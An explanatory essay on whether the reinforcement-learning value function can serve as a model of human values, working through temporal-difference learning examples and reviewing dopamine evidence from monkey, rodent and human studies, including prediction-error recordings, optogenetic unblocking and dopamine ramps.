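# The Reinforcement-Learning Value Function as a Model of Human Values

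## Reward, value and the claim about human values

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as possible over time. Computer scientists developed its mathematics for machines, drawing many early ideas from psychologists who studied animal learning, and neuroscientists have since used the same equations to describe how brains learn from food, drink and money. Most of these equations depend on the value function, a prediction of how much reward will follow from a given situation. Some writers go further and propose that the brain learns such predictions, and that a person's values, the things they care about, are these predictions or develop from them.

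To judge that proposal, one has to distinguish reward from value. They are different quantities in reinforcement learning, though everyday English hardly separates the two words, and an argument that switches from one to the other can go wrong without anyone noticing.

### States, rewards and the value function

At each step the agent is in a *state*, which is its situation described in enough detail that knowing its history would not help predict what comes next. A chess position is a state, and so is a kitchen with raw vegetables on the counter. The agent takes an *action*, enters a new state and receives a *reward*, a single number that can be positive, negative or zero. Its *policy* is the rule or tendency that determines what it does in each state. A policy can involve chance, as when a hungry person cooks on most evenings and orders a pizza on the rest.

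Rewards further in the future usually count for less. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step into the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, later rewards count for nearly as much as immediate ones.

The *value function*, V, assigns to each state s the sum of discounted rewards that the agent can expect from there on, given its policy:

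V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The E stands for "expected": an average over all the ways things might go, each weighted by its probability. Everything after r₁ in the sum is just the value of the next state, multiplied by γ. Writing it that way gives the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

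where r is the reward on the next step and s′ is the state in which the agent then finds itself. In words: a situation is worth the reward of the next step plus the discounted worth of wherever that step leads, on average. This is convenient for a learner, because it can improve its predictions one step at a time. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, for instance, corrects each prediction with the next one and does not wait to see how everything turns out.

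### Why an unpleasant step can have a high value

Suppose a hungry person has to chop vegetables and then cook them before eating. Chopping and cooking are chores, each with a reward of −1. Eating has a reward of +10 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the values are as follows.

| Situation | Next action | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vegetables | Chop | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 |
| Chopped vegetables | Cook | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 |
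| Meal on the table | Eat | +10 | 10 |

The calculation runs from the bottom row up because each value depends on the one that comes after it. Chopping is disagreeable, but standing in front of the raw vegetables with a knife still has a value of 6.2 because of the rewards that follow.

The agent could instead eat a biscuit on the counter, which gives a reward of +3 and ends the episode. If it compared only immediate rewards, it would eat the biscuit, because picking up the knife has a reward of −1. It picks up the knife when it compares values, because that action has a value of 6.2 and eating the biscuit has a value of 3.

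The same rewards can yield quite different values. If this person always leaves the kitchen after chopping, the raw vegetables are worth −1, because no reward follows the chore. If the person stays but γ is 0.1, the chopped vegetables are worth −1 + 0.1 × 10 = 0 and the raw ones −1, so the biscuit is worth more. A value therefore depends on the situation, the policy and the discount factor as well as the rewards.

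Reward and value also differ in that the agent receives reward but has to predict value, and it can predict badly. Strictly speaking, V is the true expectation, and a learner has only an estimate of it. If the stove is broken and the cook does not know, her estimate for the raw vegetables is still 6.2, and it is wrong. The −1 for chopping cannot be wrong in that way, because it is the reward she actually receives.

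It is less clear what it means to "receive" a reward when the agent is an animal. A video game supplies its own score, and an engineer who trains a robot writes the reward function by hand. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield point out that in nature no outside party scores an animal's actions. The animal perceives the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace through its ordinary senses, and has to work out for itself how rewarding they are. They call this "the reward paradox". The usual answer in the theory is to draw the boundary of the agent tightly around the part that learns and chooses, so that the rest of the body, and even the rest of the brain, counts as part of the environment. The definition of reward then still holds, but it doesn't explain what in a person produces the reward.

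People confuse reward with value most easily when they watch somebody else choose. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. An observer who treats her choice as a sign of reward will wrongly conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. She chooses it because she expects it to keep her from getting the flu. On de Font-Reaulx's account, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference the person believes it makes to the other outcomes she cares about. To use invented numbers, if flu counts as −10, no flu as 0 and the sore arm as −0.5, and the vaccine lowers her risk of flu from 20% to 5%, then the lower risk is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 and being vaccinated is worth 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. This formula compares an outcome with its absence and has no discount factor, so it is related to the Bellman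 equation but is not a special case of it. Still, it shows the same thing as the vegetables example, that something with a negative reward can be well worth having.

### Critic, actor and three claims about the brain

Many learning systems have two parts, a *critic* that estimates value and an *actor* that holds the policy and picks actions. The critic helps train the actor through the *reward prediction error*, which measures how much better or worse the reward just received and the estimated value of the new situation are, taken together, than the critic had predicted. A cook who finds the vegetables already chopped gets a positive error, even though she hasn't eaten yet, because the meal is closer than she expected.

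Studies that look for this machinery in animals often focus on dopamine neurons, the striatum and the prefrontal cortex. Dopamine neurons are nerve cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine, and most of them sit in two clusters in the midbrain. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) describes them as sending a global reward signal, in the form of prediction errors, to the striatum and the frontal cortex. The striatum is the main input area of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the forebrain that help select actions and learn from their results. The prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer just behind the forehead, is involved in planning and weighing options.

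Discussions of dopamine and human motivation often run together three claims:

- (a) The brain learns by reward prediction errors.
- (b) The brain holds predictions of long-run reward and chooses by them.
- (c) Human values are those predictions.

Some writers openly defend claim (c). Seth Herd's post on the forum LessWrong, *Human preferences as RL critic values*, suggests that the word "values" in humans "might mean almost exactly what it does in RL". Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function. The evidence weakens from (a) to (c). Herd grants that most of the good experiments are on animals and concern short, easy predictions, such as predicting a food pellet from a red light that comes on three seconds earlier. Applying these results to what a person thinks about freedom is an extrapolation.

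This step can also fail, since a creature could learn by reward prediction errors without choosing by predictions of reward. Suppose a learner playing a row of slot machines keeps a running average of all its winnings and, for each machine, a number that measures how strongly it tends to play that machine. After each pull, it raises that machine's number if the payout was above the average and lowers it if the payout was below. This learner is driven by the gap between the reward it got and the reward it expected, as in (a). But it chooses using only the tendencies, not the average, and the tendencies are not predictions of anything. Adding 1,000 to every tendency would leave its play unchanged, because only the differences matter, whereas adding 1,000 to a set of predicted payouts would make them all badly wrong.

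Some neuroscientists who doubt that the brain stores values have recommended models of this family, called policy-gradient methods. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, think that these methods do not eliminate value entirely, because the learner still needs it to learn, though not to act. In the simplest version, the learner completes an episode, adds up the discounted rewards that followed each action, and changes its tendency to take that action in proportion to the sum. For chopping, the sum is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, which is a one-off estimate of the action's value. If the learner used only the immediate reward of −1, it would learn to stop chopping and go hungry. The value is "volatile" in that the learner computes and uses it but does not keep it for the next episode.

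The difference between reward and value does not show up with slot machines, because a pull does not change the situation the player faces next, so its expected reward equals its value. As Fox and Loewenstein note, slot-machine tasks are extremely common in behavioural experiments, which may have encouraged the impression that immediate reward is all such a learner needs. Evidence of learning from reward is therefore not enough to establish claim (b). One would have to show that the predictions persist between occasions and that the animal uses them when it chooses.

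The assumptions behind the Bellman equation pose a more basic problem for (b). The equation assumes that the agent discounts by the same factor at every step, is indifferent to risk as long as the average stays the same, and can see everything relevant about its current state. Researchers have challenged all three assumptions for real animals. Fox and Loewenstein argue that where these assumptions fail, a value function in the standard sense does not exist, and anyone looking for one in the brain has to specify what more general quantity they mean. Such generalisations are available, so (b) is not hopeless, but it is less definite than it looks.

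### Three meanings of "value"

Claim (c) has a further difficulty because the word "value" has several meanings. In ordinary speech, someone who says she values honesty or her family means that she cares about it, often for its own sake. She may hold to it even when it brings her nothing. She may also fail to live up to it, as when someone who values honesty tells a lie.

For economists, value is roughly what a choice reveals. A utility function in this sense expresses a person's ranking of options in numbers, with A given a higher utility than B if the person prefers A to B. Sotala describes preferences of this kind as black boxes and counts that as a strength, since an economist can model what people will do without knowing why they do it. He also recounts a test with young children that shows a drawback. A child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and knows that she will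 get the treats from the tray she does *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five anyway. Read as a revealed preference, their choice means that they prefer fewer treats, which is implausible. A ranking also leaves out the reasons for a preference. De Font-Reaulx observes that it can record that Miriam values being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values being vaccinated because she values being free of flu.

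In reinforcement learning, value is the expected sum of discounted rewards from a state under a policy. An agent can assign values to states it has never had to choose between, so value need not match any choice. It also need not match anything a person would defend.

Neuroscience papers do not always make clear which concept they are using. In Schultz's review, experimenters measure "subjective value" through an animal's choices, and he treats utility as its formal version, so his concept is close to the economists'. A neuron whose firing follows subjective value in this sense tracks what the monkey would pick, but it takes another experiment to show that the quantity is a sum of future rewards, as (b) requires.

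Even if (b) is true and people do choose by stored or calculated predictions of reward, claim (c) could still be false. For one thing, the value function covers far too much. It assigns a number to the raw vegetables, but no one would list chopping among the things they value in life. *Human preferences as RL critic values* accepts this consequence and also applies the critic to passing subgoals, such as writing one function while finishing a piece of software. On that view, a subgoal may differ from what we call a value only in how much worth the critic assigns it and in how many contexts. This is a possible answer, but it gives up the distinction between what people seek for its own sake and what they seek as a means, which people rely on heavily in ordinary speech.

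The loss is worse if the only rewards are a few things like food, sex and avoiding injury. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) raises the objection that love and science would then be merely means of triggering those reward signals. Philosophers have long made the same objection to the theory that people pursue only pleasure.

The value function may also leave out part of what a person values. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She rejects the dietary laws, and her conscious thoughts, feelings and choices are those of a secular person. Yet when she plans her lunch, she still asks herself, "should I have meat or dairy?" Aronowitz argues that part of her old way of valuing survives in that question. In reinforcement-learning terms, it survives in the list of states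 and actions to which the value function assigns numbers, so a complete record of the numbers would miss it. Some might not call this leftover habit a value, but it still affects what she eats, because someone who asks "meat or dairy?" can end up with a different meal from someone who asks "spicy or non-spicy?"

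## How prediction errors train value, and the dopamine evidence

In the vegetables example, a person who knew every reward in advance could work out the values backwards from the meal. An animal doesn't know the rewards in advance, so it starts with poor predictions and has to improve them from experience. TD learning is a rule for doing so. Claim (a), that the brain learns by reward prediction errors, is mostly a claim that dopamine neurons carry the error term of this rule. The rule makes definite predictions about when those neurons should fire, which a small numerical example shows.

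### The rule, trial by trial

An agent leaves state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Before the step, its estimate of what lay ahead was V(s). After the step it has the reward in hand and an estimate for the new state, so r + γV(s′) is a better-informed guess at what s was worth. The reward prediction error, written δ (delta), is the gap between the new guess and the old one:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

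The learner then shifts its old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old V(s). The *learning rate*, α (alpha), is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 1 the agent would discard its old estimate at every step, which is unwise if rewards vary by chance. If α is small, the estimate averages over many occasions but changes slowly.

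Suppose a monkey sees a light (state s₁), waits a moment (state s₂) and gets a drop of juice. The juice is a reward of 1 that comes as the monkey leaves s₂, and it ends the trial, so no further value follows. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and let both states start with a value of 0.

On trial 1, the step from light to wait brings no reward and leads to a state whose value is 0, so δ = 0 and V(s₁) stays at 0. When the juice arrives, δ = 1 − 0 = 1, and V(s₂) rises to 0.5.

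On trial 2, the step from light to wait still brings no reward, but it now leads to a state with a value of 0.5. The error is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and V(s₁) rises to 0.225. The juice is now half expected, so its error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and V(s₂) rises to 0.75.

On trial 3, the error on the way from light to wait is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45, which raises V(s₁) to 0.45. The error at the juice falls to 0.25, and V(s₂) rises to 0.875. With more trials, V(s₂) approaches 1 and V(s₁) approaches 0.9.

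One more prediction error occurs when the light comes on. If the light comes at unpredictable times after a long pause, one can treat the value of the pause as 0, so the error is 0.9 times V(s₁) at the start of the trial.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error from light to wait | Error at the juice | V(s₁) afterwards | V(s₂) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
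| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.125 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| After many | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

During training, the prediction error moves from the juice back through the wait to the light. The juice is still just as rewarding, since r is 1 on every trial, but it no longer surprises the monkey. Anyone who treated δ as a measure of reward would wrongly conclude that the trained monkey had stopped caring about juice.

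If the experimenter withholds the juice from a fully trained monkey, the error at that moment is 0 − 1 = −1. V(s₂) immediately falls to 0.5, and if the juice never comes back, both values gradually fall to 0. Psychologists call this *extinction*.

This kind of learning can be slow because value moves back only one state per trial. With ten waiting states instead of one, the light would not gain any value until trial 11. But the learner never has to remember a whole episode to decide which part deserved the credit.

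### The monkey recordings of 1997

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this pattern with recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on to get fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons responded to the light and no longer to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got nothing, their firing fell well below its resting rate when the juice would have come.

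These three observations correspond to the first row of the table, the last row and the error of −1. A recent review, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, still describes the firing as "almost exactly as expected" from the theory.

The dip shows that the animal predicts when the juice will arrive, since the dip occurred more than a second after the light and nothing in between marked the moment. A model that treats the whole wait as a single state can't reproduce this timing. Schultz and colleagues therefore divided the period after the light into many short steps, each with its own weight trained by the learning rule. They admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain might keep such a record of time. They also cited an experiment that moved the juice by half a second. The neurons responded to the juice again whether it came early or late, but their firing dipped at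 the usual time only when it was late. A learner that only counted steps since the light would show a dip in both cases, so the monkeys had presumably stopped expecting the juice once they had drunk it.

Each kind of response appeared in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons. A morsel of apple and a drop of juice had much the same effect, while a puff of air to the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not set off these bursts. So the signal is close to a single number that rises when things go better than expected, without identifying what got better. Schultz and colleagues pointed out that a thirsty animal learning from this signal alone might learn to approach food. Other parts of the brain would have to keep track of which reward was which. This limits any account of human values based on dopamine, because the signal by itself could not make a person care about one thing rather than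 another of equal worth.

The burst at the light also bears on the first half of claim (b), that the brain holds predictions of long-run reward. No reward arrives when the light comes on, so under the rule the whole error at that moment comes from V(s₁), which the animal can only have learned from earlier trials. A learner of the kind Fox and Loewenstein describe, which computes a value after each episode and then discards it, would have no stored value to produce the burst. The recordings therefore suggest that some prediction persists between trials, at least for a light followed by a drop of juice a second or so later. They don't show that the monkey reaches for the lever because of that prediction. Schultz and colleagues proposed that the same dopamine signal could train both the critic and the actor, in which case the reaching could come from a trained habit in the actor.

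A recording also cannot show that the bursts cause any learning. The neurons might respond to a prediction that some other process has trained.

### Blocking, and how to undo it

One way to test for causes uses blocking, an effect psychologists have known since the 1960s, in which learning about one cue prevents later learning about another. Once a rat has learned well that a light comes before food, the experimenter adds a sound, so that light and sound come on together and food follows as before. Even after many of these pairings, when the rat hears the sound alone, it behaves as if the sound predicted nothing.

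The error rule correctly predicts that the sound gains no value, although it would if pairing events in time were enough for learning. When two cues are present, the learner adds up their predictions. After the first stage the light has a value of 1 and the new sound has a value of 0, so the error when food arrives is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, and the sound stays at 0. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* calls it a central tenet of learning theory that a reward has to be unexpected to produce learning. Blocking alone is not conclusive evidence for the error rule, however. Terao and Mizunami (2017), in *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning*, note that theories in which cues compete can also explain it, although they argue that a related effect in crickets favours the error account.

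If dopamine bursts are the prediction error, an experimenter should be able to undo the blocking by supplying a burst when the expected food arrives. Suppose the artificial burst acts as an error of +0.5. With α = 0.5, each cue present gains 0.25 in value, so the sound rises from 0 to 0.25 instead of staying at 0.

This test requires control over dopamine neurons to within a fraction of a second. Drugs act far too slowly for this, but optogenetics made it possible. Researchers breed animals in which only dopamine-producing cells carry a certain enzyme, then inject a virus that makes a light-sensitive protein only in cells that have the enzyme. Light from a thin optical fibre can then switch those cells on or, with a different protein, switch them off. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains that before optogenetics, the evidence that dopamine acts as an error signal was largely correlational.

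Steinberg and colleagues carried out the test in 2013 by stimulating rats' dopamine neurons when the fully predicted reward arrived in the second stage of a blocking experiment. The rats later treated the added cue as a predictor of reward, an effect called unblocking. According to *Heads for learning, tails for memory*, the finding shows that artificial dopamine activity can cause reward associations to form. Extinction allows a matching test, since a dopamine burst when the expected reward fails to arrive should cancel the negative error and preserve the old value. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* lists both this result and unblocking among the established effects of stimulation.

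Simpler experiments support the same conclusion. According to *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, mice spend more time in a place where light switches on their dopamine neurons, and they will press a lever to get the stimulation. Some keep pressing even when each press also shocks their feet. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in which monkeys were shown two pictures, one followed by juice and the other by the same juice plus stimulation. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys came to prefer the picture with the added stimulation, and their dopamine neurons responded more strongly to it.

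It is harder to say what the animals learned. A rat that goes to the food cup when it hears the sound may do so because the sound has gained value or because the sound now brings food to mind. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments on rats designed to separate these possibilities. ("Model-free" here refers to stored value, a number with no record of which outcome it stands for.) The cues that came before the stimulation did not gain value. Instead, the rats linked them with whatever followed, even when that was a neutral cue. On this evidence, dopamine bursts cause learning, but that learning may be broader than the rule V(s) ← V(s) + αδ allows. This would fit poorly with claim (c), which identifies our values with trained predictions of reward and not with everything that dopamine helps us learn.

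### A circuit that takes the difference

Until recently, nobody knew how dopamine neurons come to signal a TD error. The difficult part of the rule is γV(s′) − V(s), because some part of the brain has to compare the current prediction with the one from a moment ago. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) used 74 mice to look for this comparison in the connection between dopamine neurons and the striatum.

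Natural rewards make this hard to study, because water sets off learning all over the brain. Campbell and colleagues therefore replaced the water with a light pulse that activated the ends of dopamine neurons in the lateral nucleus accumbens, a region in the lower front part of the striatum. They adjusted the pulse for each mouse so that it released about as much dopamine as a drop of water would. Mice smelled one of two odours on each trial. The pulse followed one odour on 75% of its trials and never followed the other. In terms of the rule, the pulse supplied something like δ directly, without a reward r.

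Over days of training, the dopamine signal in five mice developed the features that the monkeys had shown in 1997. It rose at the odour, dipped when an expected pulse did not come, and responded less to an expected pulse. Three control mice without the light-sensitive protein showed none of these changes. The new responses were only about 5% as large as the response to an unexpected drop of water. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the stimulation was too limited, since it reached one small region on one side of the brain, or that a natural reward supplies something the pulse lacked.

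Next they looked for V in the striatum, which has two main types of output neuron with different dopamine receptors, D1 and D2. After training, the D1 neurons responded more strongly to the odour that predicted the pulse, but the D2 neurons did not. The increase lasted throughout the wait, without the dip that dopamine neurons showed, and the D1 neurons did not react to the dopamine pulse itself. A stored prediction should behave like this because it reflects what is coming, not what has just arrived. These results are some of the more direct evidence that a trained value persists in the brain from one trial to the next.

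The central experiment used mice that had never had any of this training. Campbell and colleagues made the D1 neurons fire in seven different patterns, including steady trains of pulses, an upward ramp and a downward ramp, and measured what the dopamine neurons did. To see what the rule predicts, let a steady train stand for a value that jumps from 0 to 1, stays there and drops back, and take γ = 0.9:

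| Moment | Value before | Value now | γ × now − before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train starts | 0 | 1 | +0.9 |
| Train continues | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Train stops | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dopamine followed the same pattern. It jumped when the train began, settled slightly below its resting level while the train lasted, and dipped when it ended. For the downward ramp, it jumped at the start and then stayed low for a long time. The jump was surprising because D1 neurons are inhibitory and some connect directly to the dopamine neurons. They must work partly by inhibiting other neurons that would otherwise inhibit the dopamine neurons.

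Campbell and colleagues described the connection as a filter with a quick positive part and a delayed negative part. Current input pushes dopamine up, input from a moment ago pushes it down, and the sum is roughly a difference over time. For a value that changes smoothly, this difference becomes dV/dt + (ln γ)V, where dV/dt is the rate at which V is changing. The second term is zero when γ = 1, leaving only the rate of change. A γ below 1 makes the term negative, which produces the slight sag during a steady train of stimulation. The recordings showed this sag, and it was deeper for stronger stimulation, so the TD formula fitted the data better than a plain rate of change did. It accounted for 81% of the variation in dopamine release in data held back from the fitting, and for 69% of the variation in the firing of dopamine neurons. More complicated filters did no better.

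Since the mice had no training, the wiring itself must compute the difference, and learning only has to supply the input values. In a further experiment with ordinary rewards, Campbell and colleagues temporarily silenced the lateral nucleus accumbens in mice that had learned to expect water after an odour. The dopamine response to the odour shrank and the response to the expected water grew sharply, but the response to unexpected water did not change. This is the expected pattern if the region supplies V and silencing it removes V.

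Campbell and colleagues also used the filter to estimate the discount factor, which depends on the balance between the filter's positive and negative parts. They put it at 0.53 per second. One earlier study of mice had estimated 0.56, and another about 0.9. At 0.53 per second, a reward ten seconds away counts for less than 0.2% of its size, so a prediction of this type could hardly support a plan for next week. Campbell and colleagues suggest that different dopamine neurons may have different discount factors, and that averaging over them could reproduce the discounting seen in behaviour, which does not reduce a reward's value by a constant fraction per second. Their estimates for two other parts of the striatum were closer to 1, but not significantly so. Even allowing for this, anyone who defends claim (c) needs to explain how predictions that cover only seconds could give rise to concerns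 that last for decades.

Outside researchers were impressed by the experiment but had reservations. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, quotes Nathaniel Daw of Princeton, who considers the study beautiful but adds that it is still unclear how the brain determines what a reward is worth. In the notation of the rule, the experiment explains γV(s′) − V(s) but not r. Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham would like to see the stimulation change what mice choose. So far, the mice have only made more facial movements in anticipation, and some showed the neural changes without any detectable change in movement. A value-like signal persists in the D1 neurons, as one half of claim (b) requires, but no one has yet shown the other half in this set-up, that the animal acts on the signal. Vijay Mohan Namboodiri, who has proposed a rival theory in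 which dopamine helps animals work out causes, does not think the results completely rule it out.

### Evidence in people

In humans, researchers have had to rely on drugs, Parkinson's disease and electrodes that surgeons insert for other reasons. The results are less clear than those from animals bred to have light-sensitive dopamine neurons.

In *Dopamine-dependent prediction errors underpin reward-seeking behaviour in humans*, Pessiglione, Seymour and colleagues (2006) gave 13 healthy volunteers L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, and another 13 haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors. The volunteers repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols. With one pair, they could win £1, with a probability of 0.8 for the better symbol and 0.2 for the worse. With another pair, they could lose £1, with the same two probabilities.

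The L-DOPA group won £66.7 on average and the haloperidol group £61.0. Going by the reported standard errors, this £5.7 gap is close to one standard deviation, which is large for a single dose of a drug. The groups did not differ significantly in what they lost (£26.7 and £28.9). Brain scans showed larger prediction-error signals in the striatum under L-DOPA. From the size of these signals, Pessiglione and colleagues estimated that winning £1 had the effect of £1.29 under L-DOPA and £0.71 under haloperidol, relative to £1 under a placebo. A simple learning model using those two amounts reproduced the choices of both groups.

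This became a standard reference for the view that dopamine trains human choices, but it has not replicated well. Chakroun, Wiehler and colleagues (2023), in *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males*, tried to replicate the part about gains. They tested each of 31 men on L-DOPA, haloperidol and a placebo on separate occasions, which is a more sensitive design than comparing groups of different people. The men earned an average of 39.7 rewards on L-DOPA, 39.6 on haloperidol and 40.8 on the placebo. The expected difference in the brain's error signals did not appear.

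Chakroun and colleagues used somewhat higher doses than the earlier study and left out the trials with losses, and they think leaving out those trials probably contributed to the failure. Haloperidol may also *raise* dopamine release when the experimenter wants to reduce dopamine's effect, because at low doses it mainly blocks receptors through which dopamine neurons restrain their own output. Chakroun and colleagues did find that both drugs made people settle on a choice with less evidence, which concerns how people act, not how they learn. Another study of men, *L-DOPA and oxytocin influence the neural correlates of performance monitoring*, found that L-DOPA weakened the brain's response to better-than-expected outcomes. It also notes that the 2006 result was a difference between two drugs, and that the L-DOPA group's signals did not differ from those of the placebo group. The safest reading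 is that a pill that changes dopamine levels for hours is a poor way to imitate or suppress a signal that lasts a fraction of a second.

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, and most patients take L-DOPA to compensate. *By Carrot or by Stick* (Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly, 2004) used this to test a prediction about positive and negative errors. With too little dopamine, bursts should be weak, so unmedicated patients should learn poorly from success. Medication should help with that but also fill in the dips in dopamine, so medicated patients should learn poorly from failure.

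The patients saw pairs of Japanese characters and learned by trial and error which one to pick. In the easiest pair, character A was right 80% of the time and B 20%. Afterwards they saw A and B paired with other characters. Someone who had learned mainly from success should reliably pick A, and someone who had learned mainly from failure should reliably avoid B. The nine patients on medication were better at picking A, and nine others off medication were better at avoiding B. The same pattern appeared in a second task, with 17 patients on medication and 8 off it.

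The crossover was statistically significant in both tasks (p = 0.04 and p = 0.023), and the test statistics imply that it explains a respectable share of the relevant variation, roughly 14% and 12%. The evidence for each half of the crossover is weaker. Medicated patients were not significantly better at picking the better characters in either task, and unmedicated patients were significantly better at avoiding the worse ones only in the second. Frank and colleagues also excluded three of the original twelve medicated patients, who had failed to choose A over B at test. The exclusion is defensible, but it matters in such a small group. The study supports the idea that medication shifts the balance between learning from success and learning from failure, but it had too few patients to show by how much.

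Surgery for Parkinson's disease allows more direct measurement. Some patients have electrodes implanted deep in the brain as a treatment, and surgeons record from nearby cells to find the right spot. *Human Substantia Nigra Neurons Encode Unexpected Financial Rewards* (Zaghloul, 2009) describes recordings from ten such patients, who were awake and playing a card game during the operation. They drew from a red or a blue deck, one of which paid virtual money 65% of the time and the other 35%. Over about five minutes, they went from choosing the better deck 52.5% of the time to 70%.

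Of 67 clusters of electrical spikes, 15 looked like dopamine cells. Fourteen of these 15 fired more after an unexpected win than after an unexpected loss, and there was no significant difference between expected wins and losses. This is the basic pattern expected of a prediction error, and it occurred in response to only a picture of gold coins and the ring of a cash register. The evidence that bigger errors brought more firing was marginal (p = 0.09). The sample is also a reason for caution, because the patients had lost many of their dopamine neurons to the disease. And because nobody can identify a dopamine cell with certainty from its electrical activity, the selection criteria included how the cell responded to feedback. This makes a difference between wins and losses less surprising, but it is a weaker objection to the main finding, that the difference depended on what the patient expected.

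During such operations, Ramayya, Pedisich and colleagues (2017), in *Proximity of Substantia Nigra Microstimulation to Putative GABAergic Neurons Predicts Modulation*, passed small currents through the same region while patients played a learning game. The effect on learning depended on how close the electrode was to probable GABA neurons, inhibitory cells that sit among the dopamine neurons. Unlike the light in the mouse experiments, an electric current cannot target one type of cell, so it is hard to tell which cells caused the change in learning.

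All these human studies also share the limitation of slot-machine tasks, in which expected reward and value are the same. The term γV(s′) drops out of the rule, so the error is just the payout minus the expected payout. The positive findings therefore support learning from prediction errors in general, but they do not show that people learn by passing value back along a chain of events. That step would let a prediction of reward become an attachment to something remote from any reward, and the best evidence for it still comes from monkeys and mice.

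Newer methods may narrow the gap. Researchers can record from neurons and electrochemically measure dopamine release in people, and *A computational approach to "free will" constrained by the games we play* mentions early uses of both in decision tasks. In recordings reported in 2024, while people waited to learn a trial's outcome, probable dopamine neurons fired faster if the previous trial had gone well, and faster firing went with quicker responses. In the worked example, δ is zero during a wait whose outcome is fully predicted, so steady firing that rises with expectation looks more like V than δ.

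## Findings that the simple dopamine account does not explain

Firing that rises with expectation while a person waits for an outcome has a close counterpart in rodents. As a rat or mouse approaches a place where it knows there is a reward, dopamine in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, keeps rising until the animal arrives. Under the TD rule, dopamine should stay flat once the animal knows the route, because each step brings exactly what the animal predicted and δ is therefore 0. Researchers first reported these *ramps* in 2013, and they are one of several findings that the rule can't explain in its simple form. Some of these findings concern only what dopamine does, while others raise doubts about whether animals learn a value function at all.

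### Why dopamine climbs on the way to a reward

Dopamine may signal value itself rather than errors in value. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the end of a track, the values of the last four places ramp up from 0.73 to 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

An experiment in virtual reality tested this idea by suddenly moving mice closer to a reward or farther from it. A jump forward should cause a lasting rise in dopamine if dopamine follows value, but only a brief spike if it follows the change in value, as δ does. Jumps forward caused brief rises and jumps backward caused brief falls, according to *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an article in The Transmitter by the head of the laboratory that ran the experiment. So the signal behaves like an error even in a task that produces ramps.

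It is still unclear why a well-trained animal should have any prediction error left. In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, Namboodiri argues that a lasting ramp cannot be an ordinary TD error. A positive error late in the run raises the values of earlier places, which makes the error smaller on the next run, so the ramp should disappear with training.

One reply gives the dopamine neurons two sources of value. A slow system stores values through TD learning. A fast one works them out from a map, by taking the reward at the goal and discounting it for distance. Both contribute to the estimate for the new place, but only the stored value serves as the prediction for the old one:

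δ = r + γ[½V_computed(s′) + ½V_stored(s′)] − V_stored(s)

The equal weights are just the ones the modellers chose for their simulations. The modellers leave the computed value out of the last term because the error is used to correct the stored value, so it has to measure how far the stored value is from the best available estimate. When they put the computed value on both sides, their simulated animal learned more slowly than with plain TD learning.

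Suppose a mouse already has a correct map of the four places above. The errors then depend on how much its slow system has learned:

| Step | Stored values still 0 | Stored values half learned | Stored values fully learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to second place | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Second to third place | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Third to fourth place | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0 |

The errors grow towards the goal because the computed value grows, and the ramp flattens as the stored values approach the computed ones. Until then, the animal can run the route using its computed values, which would explain why ramps continue after it has learned the task.

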